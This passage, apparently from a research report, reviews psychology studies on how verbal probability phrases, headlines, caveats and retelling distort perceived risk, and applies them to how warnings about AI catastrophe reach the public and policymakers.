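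Official ranges can also be too wide to be useful. "Less than 10%" covers both a 9% chance and a 0.1% chance, which differ by a factor of 90. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC let its authors print a narrower range when the evidence justified it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". Even then, people interpret ranges differently. Dhami and Mandel describe studies in which some readers thought the upper limit was the correct value, while others based their decision only on the lower limit.

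The order of words and numbers also affects how people interpret a forecast. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues with four versions of the same forecast. People who read "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range, while those who read "20% chance" or "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. A number at the start of a sentence is also more likely to remain if an editor cuts from the end.

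### Negative and positive phrasing

"Unlikely" and "a small chance" can express the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" draws attention to it happening. Psychologists test this by asking people to choose a reason that completes a sentence. For "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", people usually choose "it is far from the river". For "There is a small possibility…", most people choose "it is close to the river".

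The choice of phrase can change the advice people give, even when they understand the probability to be the same. Teigen describes an experiment about Marianne, a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People understood both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Of those who were given only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

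*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people on the IPCC's low-probability phrases. In one experiment, 481 British residents completed several tasks that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

| Response | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
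| Average probability given | 24% | 19% |
| Gave a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought a scientist using the phrase disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had projected | 60% | 11% |

People gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", so the other differences can't arise because "unlikely" sounds less probable. The last row shows another form of the extremity effect. Many people use "unlikely" for an outcome outside all the forecasts, which has a chance close to zero, but they translate the word as about 20%.

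Perceived disagreement also appeared when 414 people read newspaper headlines in which a climate scientist said either that something was "unlikely" to happen by 2050 or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They thought more scientists would agree with the "small possibility" version. The difference was large for a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia and small for one of less rain in Africa.

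In a further experiment, 802 people read an IPCC statement about global warming reaching 3 °C. When the statement called this "unlikely", they estimated that about 42 out of 100 scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rewording it to say that warming was "likely" *not* to reach 3 °C didn't raise the estimate, which was 40.

The evidence is mixed on whether positive phrasing makes people more worried. In one experiment, all four versions worried people about equally, but in another, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

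Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrasing for unlikely outcomes that have good evidence behind them. They accept "unlikely" for claims that lack support, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. Experts disagree about whether the possibility of an AI catastrophe has good evidence behind it, so the advice doesn't settle how to word a warning about one. Many AI researchers also disagree about the size of the risk, so a reader who took "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement would be right.

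The effect on perceived agreement may also be smaller for a forecast as extreme as human extinction. In the climate experiments, the effect weakened when the forecast was more extreme than what participants themselves expected.

### Decisions about a low risk

The best evidence that positive phrasing changes decisions is a game from the 2020 study. Fifty-five participants recruited through a university played a landslide expert deciding whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions, half after forecasts such as "unlikely" and half after forecasts such as "a small probability". They gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly. If they stayed, they lost 50 points if a landslide happened and none if it didn't.

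| Result | Negative phrasing | Positive phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to evacuate before a landslide | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated needlessly | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Positive phrasing nearly halved the most serious mistakes, but it led to more mistakes overall. Participants still scored more points with it, because the game penalized false alarms only lightly.

Under the game's scoring, if *p* is the chance of a landslide, evacuating earns an average of 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points and staying earns −50*p*. Evacuating is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than 1/15, or about 7%. The true chances in the game were 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%, so evacuating was better in every case except 1%.

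If the penalty for a needless evacuation had been 50 points instead of 5, evacuating would have been worthwhile only when the chance was above about 42%, so extra caution about a 10% or 33% risk would have lowered the score. In AI policy, whether positive phrasing leads to better decisions also depends on how burdensome the precautions are. A tiny risk might justify an additional safety test but not a long ban on a useful technology.

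Participants found the negative forecasts more useful for making decisions. But when they imagined a community that had stayed put and suffered many casualties, they trusted the forecaster more and blamed the forecaster less if the forecast had used positive phrasing.

### Whether worse outcomes sound more probable

People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. For example, they take "a small chance of rain" to mean a higher probability than "a small chance of an earthquake". Severe events are usually rare, so researchers testing whether severity matters have to separate its effect from that of frequency.

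*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites work by Harris and Corner (2011) and others, who found that the same words suggested a greater likelihood when the consequences were more severe. This would make "AI could cause catastrophe" sound more probable than "AI could cause delays".

However, human extinction is extremely severe and has never happened, so readers' estimates should rise because of its severity but fall because of its rarity. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger for a warning about AI.

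Politeness is one possible explanation for the severity effect. Teigen gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when the doctor thinks it probably is. A patient who suspects the doctor is softening the news will assume a higher probability. Readers may treat official warnings the same way if they think governments or companies play down bad news, as Jacob Coxon accused senior AI staff of doing.

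But Dhami and Mandel report that when speakers try to spare listeners' feelings, listeners can judge severe events as *less* probable than milder ones. Listeners who take a softened message literally will underestimate how likely the event is. The severity effect may therefore depend on whether people trust the source to be blunt.

Harmful outcomes can also seem more frequent than beneficial ones when the wording is the same. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, describes five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products. People thought that negative side effects that "can" happen were more common than the products' intended benefits.

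AI systems that summarise news may misread these words too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes research in which language models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, but the models' existing beliefs about a statement changed their answers far more than people's beliefs did. A model that assigned a low probability to extinction from AI might therefore understate a report's estimate when replacing a phrase with a number.

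### Chances below 1%

Most of this research used probabilities much higher than the ones experts often give for human extinction. Wark's respondents could choose 0% or 10% but nothing in between. The low-probability phrases in the 2025 experiments meant roughly 10–33%.

The 2020 study did include the IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). One sentence in the study described a real tail risk, the near-complete disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet. For this category, 59% of the American participants' estimates were within the official range, but only 31% of the British students' were. With the wording "an exceptionally small probability", the shares were slightly higher, at 69% and 35%, though these differences could be due to chance.

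Participants answered in whole percentage points, so they couldn't give 0.2% as the probability of a single event. The experiment can show that many people overestimated a chance below 1%, but not whether they would distinguish 1 in 500 from 1 in 50,000.

The landslide game offers even less evidence about very small risks. No landslide occurred in its 1% condition, so every evacuation was needless and nobody could make the more serious mistake of staying put during a landslide.

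Teigen describes a health authority's proposal to call risks "high" above 1%, "moderate" between 0.01% and 1%, and "low" below 0.01%. Students and doctors thought a "low" risk meant about 5–10%, at least 500 times the proposed limit. The Lancet commission also described the likelihood of extinction from AI as low. A reader who understood "low" as 5–10% would have assumed a much higher chance than the superforecasters' 0.4%, and a higher one than the AI specialists' 3%.

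Words still influence people when the text gives an exact number. In another study that Teigen reviewed, people read about complications that affected 2 in every 1,000 patients. They considered these worse when the text called the risk "high" than when it called it "low". That rate is 0.2%, the same as the invented expert panel's figure for the overall risk of catastrophe.

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, apart from the intelligence staff in Wark's survey and some of the doctors and security practitioners in the reviews. Most judged climate forecasts, medical risks or consumer products. Juanchich and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results still needed testing with climate scientists and policymakers.

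### Two halves of one warning

Suppose a report says, "AI could cause catastrophe, but this is highly unlikely," where "highly unlikely" is meant as a 1% chance. A headline might include only the claim that AI could cause catastrophe, while a minister's speech might mention only that catastrophe is highly unlikely.

The headline "AI could cause catastrophe" gives no estimate of the chance. A reader asked to translate "could" into a number might answer 50%, although answers would vary widely. That answer doesn't necessarily mean the headline has convinced the reader that the risk is 50%, because most people already have an opinion about AI, and translating a word for a researcher is different from changing one's mind. But the experiments suggest that the headline is much more likely to make the chance seem too high than too low.

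Someone who reads only "An AI catastrophe is highly unlikely" should guess closer to 1%. People in the 2025 experiments took "unlikely" to mean about 19–24%, and adding "highly" should lower that. NATO's scale defines "highly unlikely" as below 10%, while the British yardstick defines it as 10–20%. If these official definitions are a rough guide, the reader might guess 5–20%, which would still be 5 to 20 times too high.

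The second half may nevertheless lead readers to take the risk *less* seriously than its writers intended. "Unlikely" brings to mind reasons why the catastrophe won't happen, and people in the landslide game took fewer precautions after forecasts of this kind. A reader could put the chance at 10% and still act as if it were zero.

Teigen advises communicators to phrase a message in more than one way, for example "likely, but far from certain". The report could say, "There is about a 1 in 100 chance that AI will cause catastrophe, so we consider it highly unlikely." This sentence gives the number first, uses positive phrasing for the risk and then adds the reassurance. If an editor cut everything after the comma, readers would still see the probability.

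## How headlines and retelling change what people believe

People usually read a probability word in a headline or an article, among other claims, and may later repeat the message to someone else. Psychologists have therefore also tested whole messages, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

### Reading past a misleading headline

An editor can defend an incomplete headline by pointing to the article below it. City A.M., for example, left "highly unlikely" out of its headline on the GO-Science paper but included it in the fourth paragraph. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested how well an article corrects the impression its headline gives. In the first experiment, people read whole articles under headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one.

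StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), quoting The New Yorker, reports that readers of an article about two opposite burglary trends better remembered the one in the headline. They still drew sound conclusions from factual articles like this one, because the headline was obviously lopsided and they allowed for it. Misleading headlines on opinion articles also affected readers' conclusions.

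The second experiment used crime stories with a photograph of either the criminal or the victim. According to 5election's *HOW HEADLINES CHANGE THE WAY WE THINK* (2015), people rated a victim's face more negatively when the headline was about the criminal, even though both the story and the caption made clear who was in the picture. The 5election article concludes that subtle misdirection does more damage than blatant misdirection, which readers notice and correct.

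Later research doesn't fully support that conclusion. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that people relied more on false claims that a text stated outright than on ones it only implied. *Combatting rumors around the French election* found that 217 people remembered fact-checking articles equally well whether the headline asked a question or denied the rumour.

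None of these experiments tested the effect of removing a probability from a headline. The burglary experiment comes closest, because its article contained both facts and its headline only one. Its result suggests that someone who reads the headline "AI could wipe out humanity" and then the whole article may understand the risk correctly at the time, but later remember "could" better than "highly unlikely".

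Many people share stories without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. Users shared about 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them first. They did this more often with politically extreme content than with neutral content.

The figure doesn't mean that 75% of readers stop at the headline. Some users may have read the article elsewhere, and people who share links may differ from people who only read them. The data also came from a single platform, although Penn State reports that the researchers expected similar behaviour on others. But someone who forwards an unopened link has read only the headline and the short description beneath it, so a hedge in the fourth paragraph can't have influenced them.

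### What caveats do to confidence, interest and trust

There were good reasons to expect a caveat at the end of an article to fail. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still referred to the cylinders when asked about the cause. Caveats might also make a story confusing or dull.

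Bott and colleagues asked 83 people to read nine short science stories and rate how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. Adding a caveat that more research was needed lowered the rating by about 14 points, and a caveat that also gave a specific reason lowered it by 19. These are large effects, at 0.90 and 1.18 standard deviations. A separate group of 81 people rated how interesting the stories were, and caveats changed their ratings by less than half a point. A third group found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats as without.

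The researchers then tried caveats that made no sense. After a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, they introduced an irrelevant fact about activity in part of the brain as "one caveat to the findings". Perceived confidence still fell by about 6 points. Readers were apparently responding partly to being told there was a caveat, regardless of its content. A caveat in a story about AI catastrophe might therefore make readers generally more doubtful without giving them a better idea of the odds.

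Bott and colleagues tested whether editors dislike caveats even if readers don't mind them. They gave 29 journalism students 40 minutes in a mock newsroom to decide which of a set of health press releases deserved a story. The students chose releases with caveats about as often as those without. Of the reasons they gave for their decisions on releases with caveats, 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 concerned other things, such as novelty or audience size.

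The participants were a small group of students, and working editors may be less patient. But the result agrees with the randomised trial of real press releases, in which adding caveats did not noticeably reduce coverage. Neither study measured whether readers share a cautious story as readily as a confident one.

Officials may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text with an official estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

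| Rating | Number only | Number and range | Number and vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. A range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The researchers also ran a test with 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the live BBC News website. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the official figure of 3.9% seem slightly less certain, but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

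People noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. In one experiment, halving or doubling the width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. If people read estimates of catastrophe the same way, a range of 0.1% to 20% might seem about as uncertain as one of 1% to 2%. A single hedge had even less effect, as readers thought an unemployment figure described as "estimated" was no less certain than the bare number.

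These were all estimates of existing facts, and people might be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a Covid-19 hospitalisation rate, then gave 2,309 people in the UK estimates of either current or future Covid deaths. Giving a range had little effect on trust, whether the deaths were current or future, while a vague statement of uncertainty could lower trust in both the numbers and their source. However, the paper cites an earlier study in which a range for future deaths reduced trust in scientists.

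GO-Science's "insufficient evidence to rule out" is more like the vague sentence than the range. On this evidence, a numerical range would probably have done less damage to trust in the office, if its experts could have agreed on one. Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from survey data, but a range for human extinction would mostly reflect how much experts disagree.

### How a message changes as people retell it

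Officials often hear about a report from a colleague who heard about it from someone else. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that recreated this process. Fifteen chains of about ten people each discussed triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical that almost none of them had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on the chemical's benefits and harms, then talked to the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

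In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which only 13 remained one step later. Three of the original 30 reached the final conversation, all distorted, along with two of the seven pieces that later members of the chain had added.

Other chains kept different details. One ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on damage to the environment. Someone who heard only the last conversation in each chain could have thought the conversations were about different reports.

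Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. About 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remained at the tenth position, according to curves the researchers fitted to all the chains. If a chain started with equal numbers of each, the alarming share would rise from 50% to about 69%, even though most of the alarming statements would have disappeared too.

People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on the alarming statements and drop the reassuring ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The correlation was fairly weak (0.25), so many people didn't fit the pattern.

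The message also changed the listener's opinion. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and scored each message by the share of its positive and negative statements that were negative. On average, listeners moved about 45% of the way from their original opinion towards the message:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.45 × (message − old opinion)

Suppose two people hear a balanced message, with a score of 0.5. A worried listener who starts at 0.9 will end at 0.72, and a relaxed one who starts at 0.2 will end at about 0.34. Both end up closer to the message, but the worried listener will probably retell it in a more alarming form and the relaxed one in a more reassuring form. The next person in each chain will move towards that altered version.

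Moussaïd and colleagues simulated many such chains on a computer. A balanced message became alarming when everyone started out worried and usually became reassuring when everyone started out calm, so retelling doesn't always exaggerate a risk. The people in the experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which may be one reason alarm grew. A warning about AI passed through a department full of sceptics might become milder at every step.

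Human extinction is a more frightening subject than a soap ingredient. Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for dangers that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared one such risk, nuclear energy, with a less dreaded one, food additives. The 154 participants formed 14 chains and passed written messages from one person to the next. The first person in each chain read articles that balanced positive and negative statements.

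Negative statements made up 74% of the total in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people write more negatively about a dreaded subject, and weaker evidence that dread makes messages turn negative faster as they are retold.

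Jagiello and Hills also tested whether reintroducing the original articles would help. At the sixth position, they split each chain in two. One person received only the latest message, while the other also read the original articles. People who read the originals distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't, and added more new information. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who saw only the latest message.

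Only seven people reread the nuclear articles, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. If the result is correct, a minister who reads the full text of an AI report after hearing alarming accounts of it may get the facts right and still dwell on the worst of them.

People who said they knew more about their subject beforehand changed their opinions less. Across all the chains, they also passed on a smaller share of negative statements, but in the nuclear chains alone, the effect of knowledge on the messages was too small to distinguish from chance.

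### Headlines about AI extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on AI headlines. They recruited 10,800 people in the US and UK for three studies in 2024. Each treatment group read five headlines and opening texts on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

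The researchers asked whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 10, and how significant its impact would be.

On a five-point scale, existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, a 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

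The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second study, ratings of the impact of these harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline result after correction. The larger third study found no such fall. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

None of the scales measured a probability. Someone who rates the likelihood of extinction at 3 out of 10 may mean 30%, or "unlikely" with 1% in mind. The capability question was even harder to interpret, because it combined what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem after their first study and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

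The experiments also didn't compare a hedged headline with an unhedged one, so they don't show what happens when an editor cuts "highly unlikely". They show that reading several headlines about existential risk can make people take it somewhat more seriously, but the control group read nothing, so part of the effect may have come simply from bringing up extinction.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts it as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide them between the two.

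In an experiment reported in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, coverage that amplified the risks of using generative AI for health advice made people see this use as considerably riskier. Opinions about a practical use may be easier to change than opinions about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential. A headline could therefore raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction without making them more likely to act.

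Few researchers have asked people for a probability before and after a message about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken at a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The survey adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but specified that AI development would be "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median afterwards was 70%.

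The audience had chosen to attend, and its starting estimate was about ten times the 5% median among AI researchers. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The answers also came in broad bands, so a fairly small change in opinions could have moved the median from one band to the next. Even if the talk raised people's estimates by 20 points, the survey can't show whether they became better calibrated, because nobody knows the true probability.

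A survey by AI Impacts found much smaller changes. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a summary written by an AI model, reports that about 570 people read arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which suggests that many had no firm number in mind. Neither survey tested headlines.

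### From a short test to months of coverage

Nearly all these experiments tested students or members of the public, most of them just after they had read or heard something once. An official who works on AI may see headlines about extinction every week for years. Officials presumably forget details and notice caveats much as other people do, so the patterns may well apply to them, but the size of the effects could be different.

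Repetition could increase these effects, because people tend to find a headline more believable when they have seen it before. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found in two experiments that this tendency weakened when people considered whether a headline was true the first time they saw it. An official who has to assess a claim for a minister may therefore be less affected by repetition, but one who skims headlines every morning probably won't be. *Illusory implications* found that people can come to believe false statements after only incidental exposure to them.

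These studies dealt with claims that are either true or false, but checking whether AI "could" cause extinction wouldn't show how likely extinction is. Repetition might make the danger feel more familiar, and perhaps more likely, without anyone believing anything false.

Officials' knowledge should make them harder to sway, as knowledge did for participants in the retelling chains. But officials often talk to colleagues who share their views, and the simulated chains drifted furthest among like-minded people. Pressure at work may matter less than expected, since *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that stress weakened the effect of retelling.

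A number can also mean different things to the people who state it and the people who hear it. Axios reported in September 2026 that a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside the labs increasingly heard it as a safety alarm, because almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An official could therefore remember Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" exactly and still treat it as more certain than he did.

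## What is known about policymakers

Officials might judge probabilities better than the students and members of the public in most of these experiments, and they have sources of information besides the news, so a shortened warning may affect them differently. They can also respond in different ways. A minister can pay attention to AI catastrophe without worrying about it, worry about it without having a probability in mind, or put the chance at 10% and still oppose a new law.

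### How well officials judge probabilities

The largest test of officials' calibration is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries, all studying at one of four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, so Friedman could check them immediately. Some officials answered in words instead of percentages.

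| Official's estimate | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

The officials were overconfident, meaning their estimates were too close to 0% or 100%. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online did about as badly.

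Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a statement a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. They usually gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

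Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The improvement came almost entirely from giving more cautious estimates, and they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

In the second row of the table, things officials gave a 10% chance were true about a third of the time. True statements were common in these surveys, so an official who dismissed one too confidently was often wrong. Real disasters are much rarer, so this result doesn't show that officials underestimate the chance of unlikely disasters. If only one in a thousand feared disasters happened, an official who gave each a 10% chance would be overestimating the risk a hundredfold.

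Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance of whatever outcome they were asked about. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false, and he advises analysts to consider several possible outcomes together. A headline about AI catastrophe mentions only one outcome, so it could raise officials' estimates in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how large this bias would be for an event with a chance of 1% or less.

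Officials gave these answers quickly in a survey, and they probably take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. However, a minister glancing at a headline is more like someone answering a survey than like an analyst writing a forecast.

### How officials revise their beliefs

Officials may be slow to accept a forecast even when they see all of it. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators. The policymakers first estimated how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall within each of four ranges. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. The policymakers then saw climate models' forecasts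 for a particular path of emissions and estimated the chances again for that path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly and another 61% moved towards them, but on average their new estimates stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar beliefs and moved further towards the forecasts. The policymakers moved more when the chart showed each model's forecast as a separate dot alongside the average and range. The added dots made no significant difference to the students, so a format that works for the public may not be the best one for officials.

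Bosetti and colleagues could not tell why the policymakers changed their estimates so little. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students were, and negotiators may have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. Some may have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question, which would make their answers more reasonable than they look. If officials do hold on to their first estimates, an official who learns of an AI risk from a headline might keep much of that impression even after reading the full report.

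Officials also pay too little attention to how reliable evidence is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, interviewed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme such as free school meals would raise school enrolment, both before and after seeing study results.

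Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Variance measures uncertainty, so a less certain study gets less weight. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points and a study finds a rise of 4. If the official's belief and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is three times as large, *k* is 0.25 and the new estimate should be 2.5.

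People in the experiment took too little account of how precise each study was. They also changed their expectations more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers, researchers and aid staff showed similar biases, but the policymakers started out more confident than the researchers despite knowing less about the programmes.

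If officials treat AI forecasts in the same way, they will give too much weight to rough guesses about extinction and too little to well-supported figures. The preference for good news might make them discount warnings, but Vivalt and Coville studied expectations about aid programmes, and officials may respond differently to threats. People paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no sample to report.

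### What reaches officials

Senior officials may read neither a report nor the news about it. Vivalt and Coville note that high-level policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their experiment. A briefing can include the probability that a headline left out, but its writer can also misjudge the evidence. Policymakers do seem to value research findings. As evidence, Vivalt and Coville cite *How Research Affects Policy*, in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured how much Brazilian municipal leaders would pay to learn the results of studies.

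Surveys of what people read in Washington come mostly from public relations firms and cover general habits rather than particular stories. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) reports a poll of 400 policymakers, political professionals and other influential people, in which 53% thought social media had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy and 18% thought traditional media still had more influence. Three-quarters used social media regularly, but only 9% trusted it most. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) found that Democrats read a lot of news sites, Republicans preferred newsletters, and supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement favoured X and online searches. A newsletter item or a post can be as short as a headline, so these habits don't show how much of a warning reaches readers.

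Policymakers also get information from AI systems. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, which put AI level with experts and web searches. About 42% were likely to use AI for background research on policies and issues. If an official asks an AI system about a report, the answer could restore a missing hedge or omit another.

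Some officials receive the original document directly. At the launch of the UN panel's report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said it was going to every government that morning, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Governments could therefore check the exact wording on the day of the headlines, though officials may not have read it.

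Campaign groups also brief politicians in person. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, had about three people working directly on the British parliament in 2025 and early 2026, starting with no contacts there, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk followed, and in March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill. Some of this might have happened without the campaign. An MP who opened a debate in December 2025 thanked two members of another group, PauseAI, for helping to prepare for it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Politicians briefed this way get more information about extinction risk than a headline contains, but it comes from people who want them to act.

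Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the influence of news coverage on which subjects politicians take up. They generally find this influence easier to detect in speeches and parliamentary questions than in laws and budgets, which take more time and resources. Because agenda-setting concerns attention, it doesn't show whether politicians think a danger is likely.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026. This looks like a strong case of agenda-setting, but many of them responded on X, where Coxon had posted, so they may have read his own words rather than a headline.

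The subject was not new to policymakers either. In April, members of a congressional subcommittee had aired their fears about AI at a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which TIME published on the day of Coxon's post, already covered bills to ban superintelligent AI. The post and its coverage probably brought the bills more attention, but they can't explain why politicians had written them.

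### How political leaders worded the danger

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 22-word extinction statement accurately and in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts, and called for a global panel on AI like the IPCC. Her quotation, like the statement itself, did not indicate how likely extinction was, but it gave the warning more official standing. European AI policy was already under way, as the Commission had proposed its AI Act more than two years earlier.

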